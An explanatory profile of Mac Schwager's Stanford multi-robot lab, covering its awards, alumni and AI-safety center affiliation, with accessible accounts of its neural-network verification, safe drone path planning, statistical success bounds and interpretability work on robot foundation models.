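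The lab's work on soft robots is further from its usual subject. Usevitch, Hammond and colleagues (2020), in *An untethered isoperimetric soft robot*, built a frame of inflated tubes with motorized rollers that pinch the tubes to form joints. Moving a roller along a tube lengthens one edge of the frame and shortens its neighbour by the same amount. The total length and the volume of air stay constant, so the robot needs no pump or air hose. A human-sized version could roll along and handle objects. Schwager wrote the paper with Allison Okamura, Sean Follmer and Elliot Hawkes, among others. Hawkes, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Stanford News (2020) that moving the air around is more efficient than pumping it and makes the robot much faster.

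### Recent work and prizes

Several of the lab's recent papers return to cooperation between robots with newer tools. *HAMMER* (2025) lets different kinds of robots map a scene together using Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many soft-edged coloured blobs fitted to camera images. It also adds information about what the objects are. *SIREN* (2025) aligns such maps from several robots without a first guess at how they fit together. In *Latent Theory of Mind* (2025), robots handle objects cooperatively using a decentralized diffusion model, a type of generative model better known for producing images. Culbertson and colleagues had instead derived their controller from the physics of the object.

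The awards since 2018 recognize both individual papers and Schwager's wider work.

| Year | Award | Recipient or paper |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Young Faculty Award, DARPA (the US defence research agency) | Schwager |
| 2018 | Google Faculty Research Award | Schwager |
| 2018 | Best Paper in Robot Manipulation, ICRA | *Decentralized Adaptive Control for Collaborative Manipulation* |
| 2018–19 | Outstanding Professor Award, Stanford student chapter of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) | Schwager |
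| 2019 | Toshio Fukuda Young Professional Award, International Conference on Intelligent Robots and Systems | Schwager |
| 2020 | Best Paper in Multi-Robot Systems, ICRA | Probably *Distributed Multi-Target Tracking for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* |
| 2026 | Best Paper Award for 2025, *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* | *GRaD-Nav++* |

The Multi-robot Systems Lab names the winners of the two ICRA prizes but not their papers. The 2018 winners were Culbertson and Schwager, who presented the early version of their object-carrying work at ICRA that year. That version controlled only the object's velocity and required the measured point to be at the centre of mass. The 2020 winners were Ola Shorinwa, Javier Yu, Trevor Halsted, Alex Koufos and Schwager. Among Schwager's publications that year, the tracking paper is the best match by subject and date, but his publication list does not give its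 authors.

Schwager's own list of honours stops at 2020. The most recent prize in the table went to his student Qianzhong Chen at ICRA 2026 in Vienna, for a paper on drones that navigate with the help of a vision-language model, which is trained on both images and text. The Stanford Robotics Center reported the award in *Allison Okamura, Somil Bansal, Karen Liu, and Mac Schwager are Recognized*.

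### Where the lab's members went

In December 2026 the Multi-Robot Systems Lab listed 37 alumni, most with a current employer or university. Seven are now professors. Alyssa Pierson is back at Boston University, where she was one of Schwager's doctoral students. Kevin Leahy, also listed among the Boston doctoral students, is at Worcester Polytechnic Institute. Culbertson is at Cornell and Nathan Usevitch is at Brigham Young University; the lab announced both men's doctoral defences. The other three are Negar Mehr at Berkeley, David Fridovich-Keil at the University of Texas at Austin and Roya Firoozi at Waterloo, but the lab does not state whether these three were students, postdocs or visitors.

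Several former lab members have joined self-driving vehicle companies. Mingyu Wang and JunEn Low went to Waymo, Ravi Haksar and Patrick Washington to Zoox, and Joe Vincent to Waabi. Haruki Nishimura and Javier Yu are at Toyota Research Institute, which helped fund the drone racing research. Of these seven, the lab has announced doctoral defences for Mingyu Wang, Haksar, Vincent, Nishimura and Yu. Kunal Shah is at the chipmaker NVIDIA, Zijian Wang is at Meta, and Riccardo Spica, who led the racing paper, is at MBDA Missile Systems.

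Shah's doctoral thesis, *Safe large-scale aerial survey planning for multi-robot systems* (2021), grew out of the penguin project. Its library record lists Schwager and Mark Cutkosky as joint supervisors, so a defence announced by the lab does not necessarily mean that Schwager was the only supervisor.

In April 2026, Schwager's Stanford profile named ten doctoral students whose dissertations he was supervising: the prizewinner Qianzhong Chen, Maggie Wang, John Tucker, Gadi Sznaier Camps, Jiankai Sun, Suning Huang, Aaron Feldman, Polo Contreras, Maximilian Adang and Timothy Chen. He was also co-supervising Colton Crosby. By December, Timothy Chen had joined the list of alumni and was working at a startup.

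## What connects his work to AI safety?

Schwager is an affiliated faculty member of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which does research, teaching and policy work within the School of Engineering. The computer scientist Clark Barrett co-directs it with two of Schwager's colleagues in aeronautics and astronautics, Grace Gao and Mykel Kochenderfer. The center's *Executive Overview* (February 2026), written for prospective corporate members, describes Schwager's contribution as multi-robot systems and "distributed safe coordination" of aircraft, cars and collaborative robots. It lists his courses on robot autonomy, feedback control and state estimation among the center's AI safety courses, although all three are general robotics and control courses.

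The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People* page lists four of the ten doctoral students whose dissertations he was supervising in April 2026. Timothy Chen works on safety in learned environments, Polo Contreras on multi-robot systems, Aaron Feldman on statistical performance guarantees, and Jiankai Sun on reliable and efficient AI systems.

It is not clear when Schwager joined the Stanford Center for AI Safety. The center's 2024 membership document, *Affiliates Program*, already includes him. Its people page still lists him as an assistant professor, a title he held until 2021, so his entry there may be older than that document, though someone could also have copied an outdated title later.

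His group's research connects him to AI safety more strongly than the listing does. Several of the group's papers are about how to determine, before people rely on a machine-learned system, what it will do.

### Proving what a neural network will do

In his 2005 master's thesis, Schwager looked for ways to verify controllers that retune themselves. He and his doctoral student Joseph Vincent later took up a similar problem for neural networks. They presented their method, reachable polyhedral marching, at a conference in 2021. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) extended the method to systems that run continuously, and a journal published that work in 2025.

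The method is for networks made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU is an artificial neuron that passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network's output changes linearly with its input. A very small network might compute

y = max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1).

Below x = 0, both neurons are off and y is 0. Between 0 and 1, y equals x. Above 1, y equals 2x − 1. If an output of 3 or more is dangerous, only inputs above 1 can produce a dangerous output. Solving 2x − 1 ≥ 3 shows that the inputs that do are exactly those with x ≥ 2. Testing sample inputs could suggest this answer but not prove it.

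With more inputs, the regions are flat-sided shapes called polyhedra, and the method walks from one to the next:

1. It starts at any input and records which neurons are on.
2. Each neuron's state places a linear limit on the input. Together these limits enclose the region in which the same neurons stay on. The method discards any limit that the others already imply.
3. Each remaining limit is a wall shared with a neighbouring region. The method crosses it by switching the neurons that change state there.
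4. It repeats this from every new region until it has found them all.

Within each region, it can calculate exactly which outputs are possible (the forward reachable set) or which inputs lead to a given set of outputs (the backward reachable set). It can stop at the first dangerous input it finds, whereas earlier exact methods worked through the network layer by layer and produced no result until the end.

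Vincent and Schwager tested this on networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-warning system for unmanned aircraft. The networks should never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Two of the four networks they checked broke this rule, and the method found a violation in each within 0.01 seconds. The fastest earlier exact reachability method took more than 5 seconds. For the two networks that obeyed the rule, the new method had to search everything and took about twice as long as the earlier one. It was faster on all four than Reluplex, a verification program that Barrett, Kochenderfer and another member of the center, David Dill, had helped develop.

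Vincent and Schwager also computed regions of attraction, the sets of starting states from which a system settles at a particular resting state. Their method starts with a small region around the resting state and works backwards in time. Some networks are continuously reversible, meaning that each output comes from exactly one input and small changes in the output correspond to small changes in the input. For these networks, the method only has to search outwards from regions it has already found. On a learned model of an oscillator, it visited 2,735 of 33,946 regions and took 1 minute instead of 16. The abstract of the 2025 version gives a 15-fold speedup.

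The largest example was an aircraft that steers along a runway using images from a camera on its wing. Vincent and Schwager combined a network that predicts the camera image, the network that steers, and a third that predicts how the aircraft moves. The combined network had 93,298 regions, which took 44 hours to compute. It had two stable resting states, so where the aircraft ends up depends on where it starts. For each resting state, they found a set of starting states from which the aircraft is certain to settle there. But the images came from a flight simulator, and the proof applies to a real aircraft only if the predicted images and movements are accurate enough.

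The number of regions limits how far the method can scale. Vincent and Schwager cite an empirical rule that a network with N neurons and n inputs has roughly Nⁿ regions. With 100 neurons, that is about 10,000 regions for two inputs and 10 billion for five. The runway example was manageable because its state was only two numbers, the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. Analysing a network over every possible camera image would be far beyond this method.

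### Planning a path through a map of blobs

Even a well-understood controller needs information about where the obstacles are. *Splat-Nav* (Chen, Shorinwa and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) uses Gaussian splatting, a kind of map made of soft-edged blobs. The lab also uses these maps in *HAMMER* and *SIREN*.

A Gaussian blob fades gradually and has no surface for a robot to avoid, so Chen and colleagues cut each one off at one standard deviation from its centre, which turns the map into solid ellipsoids. They also enclose the robot in an ellipsoid. The planner finds a rough route to the goal, then builds a corridor around it from convex, flat-sided regions in which the robot cannot touch any obstacle. Zhou's buffered Voronoi cells similarly kept robots from colliding with each other.

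Finally, the planner fits a smooth path made of Bézier curves through the corridor. A few control points determine each curve, and the curve never leaves the convex shape they span. If all of a curve's control points are inside one region of the corridor, the whole curve is too, so the planner does not have to check it point by point.

A second program estimates the drone's position about 25 times a second by matching its camera images to the map. The planner can calculate a new path more than twice a second. In simulations, the planner's paths never touched the ellipsoids, while four versions of a planner that used a cloud of points sometimes caused collisions or found no path. The team flew a real drone more than 120 times. With the second program estimating its position, the drone flew as safely and as fast as it did with motion capture or a standard onboard tracking system, and nobody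 had to align the tracking system with the map by hand.

The planned path is guaranteed to avoid every ellipsoid in the map, but the drone may hit an obstacle that the map is missing, such as a glass door that the cameras failed to capture and that could look like free space. Chen and colleagues write that "we cannot avoid what we cannot see". The drone must also know its position accurately and follow the path closely.

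The cutoff matters too. A blob with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres counts as solid out to 10 centimetres from its centre. A cutoff enclosing 99% of the blob would extend that to about 34 centimetres. Chen and colleagues considered the larger cutoff too cautious because the outer parts are nearly transparent. They found that the smaller one closely matched the depths in the rendered map, and left a more careful calibration to future work.

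The group went on to study maps that are still being built. *SAFER-Splat* (2024) uses a control barrier function while the map is updated online. This is a mathematical condition on a robot's commands that keeps the robot within a safe set of states. *OA-MPC*, another 2024 paper on Schwager's publication list, is about moving obstacles that the robot has not yet seen.

### What 20 successes can prove

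Many robots now learn tasks by imitating human demonstrations, an approach called behaviour cloning. Their neural networks are often too complex to verify exactly, and an accurate model of the robots' surroundings may not exist. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024), Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues instead treated the robot as a black box and calculated what one can conclude about it from a limited number of trials.

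Suppose a robot succeeds in 20 out of 20 independent trials. If its true success rate is p, the probability of this result is p²⁰, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.86. A robot with a success rate below 86% would therefore have less than a 5% chance of a perfect record, so 86% is a lower bound on the true rate at 95% confidence, known as the Clopper-Pearson bound. Ruling out rarer failures takes many more trials. Supporting a claim of 99% reliability in the same way would take 299 successes without a failure.

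Vincent and colleagues use a less common bound that is tighter on average. They calculate it after adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. With 20 successes and a random number of 0.5, the bound rises to about 89%. The method has the stated confidence over many uses, but two people with identical data can get different answers. With 20 successes, a random number above 0.95 would even give a lower bound of 100% under the paper's formula. For a single decision about safety, the ordinary bound may be easier to defend.

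They tested the method on a robot arm that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. With unfamiliar, non-red objects on the table, the arm succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, which gave a lower bound of 64% on its success rate. With another red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, and the bound fell to 3.5%. A user who needed a 60% success rate could accept the robot in the first setting but not in the second.

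The ice trials also show why a bound applies only to conditions like those in the tests. The robot and its training were the same in both settings, yet one extra object caused most attempts to fail. The bound also requires independent trials under unchanging conditions. These requirements are not met if experimenters keep testing until they like the score, or if the light changes at sunset partway through.

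Vincent and colleagues tested the calculation in simulation by changing colours in five tasks and computing 100 bounds for each, using 40 trials per bound. The success-rate bounds were correct between 90% and 97% of the time, close to the intended 95%. Changing an object's colour hurt performance badly in some tasks and hardly at all in others, and the researchers could not say why.

A later paper from the group, *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2025), deals more directly with changing conditions. It describes a controller that adapts when it meets conditions unlike its training data. The controller uses conformal prediction, which sets margins of error from a model's past mistakes.

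### Looking inside robot foundation models

Trials can show that a robot fails when the scene changes, but not what it has learned instead of the task. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), including Schwager, examined the neural network itself to find out. Vision-language-action (VLA) models take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. They are a type of foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers then adapt to particular tasks.

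The layer that Swann and colleagues studied most closely holds 2,048 numbers at each moment. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because the network spreads many concepts across them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns a set of patterns, called features, and reconstructs the numbers from a few features at a time. The autoencoder in this study had 2,048 features and could use at most 100 at once.

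The researchers called a feature general if it responded to the same kind of event, such as a gripper closing on an object, in many recordings, and memorized if it was tied to one recording or scene. For each of two datasets, they labelled 30 features by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest by measures such as the share of recordings in which a feature was active and how long it stayed active.

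Most features were memorized. The share was 97% across four layers in a model adapted to LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and 89% in a model adapted to DROID, which contains much more varied recordings of real robots. Swann and colleagues put more weight on the difference than on the percentages and conclude that varied data produces more general features. This is plausible, but they used a separate classifier for each dataset, so some of the difference could come from the classifiers. They also acknowledge that the method can misclassify a general feature as memorized if it responds to a rare event.

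The team tested whether features affect behaviour by strengthening one at a time while a simulated robot worked. One feature was normally active when the gripper was lined up above an object. When they strengthened it, the robot hovered over the object without picking it up. Another was normally active while the robot carried an object to its destination. Strengthening it made the robot skip the pickup and go straight to the destination, and in one run the robot pushed a basket out of the way.

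These results are good evidence that some features influence what the robot does. But many features that looked easy to interpret had little effect or unpredictable effects, and the team did not test steering on a physical robot. Swann and colleagues suggest that a monitor could eventually warn users when a robot is replaying a memorized movement, but they have not built one.

Other groups are studying the same kind of model. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues look for action-related features that simple linear methods can detect and control in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*. Hugo Buurmeijer and Aiden Swann worked on both papers, but Schwager was not an author of this one. Grant, Zhao and Wang independently ran more than 25,000 trials on three models for *Not All Features Are Created Equal* and found that vision dominates how the models combine their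 inputs.

### What Schwager has said about safety

His clearest public statement is about self-driving cars. On Stanford University's podcast *The Future of Everything* in January 2023, he told the host, Russ Altman, that autonomous cars will reach "a level of safety that surpasses that of human drivers", though "it may take a little while". The episode was about how autonomous vehicles can coordinate safely with each other and with people, which is close to the center's description of his work.

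Two papers he co-wrote discuss safety more broadly. The survey *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023) lists evaluating safety and measuring uncertainty among the problems that need more research. In the other paper, Swann and colleagues argue that robot safety should mean more than avoiding collisions, limiting force and staying stable. A home robot, for example, should also avoid hot surfaces and handle sharp objects properly.

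The Stanford Center for AI Safety describes its wider mission as making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and beneficial for humanity". Its affiliates include Steve Luby, who studies catastrophic risks from AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and others who work on fairness or mental health. Schwager's affiliation therefore doesn't indicate his views on any of these subjects. A brief search of the web and news found no other interview with him about safety, and no statement by him on catastrophic AI risk or AI regulation.
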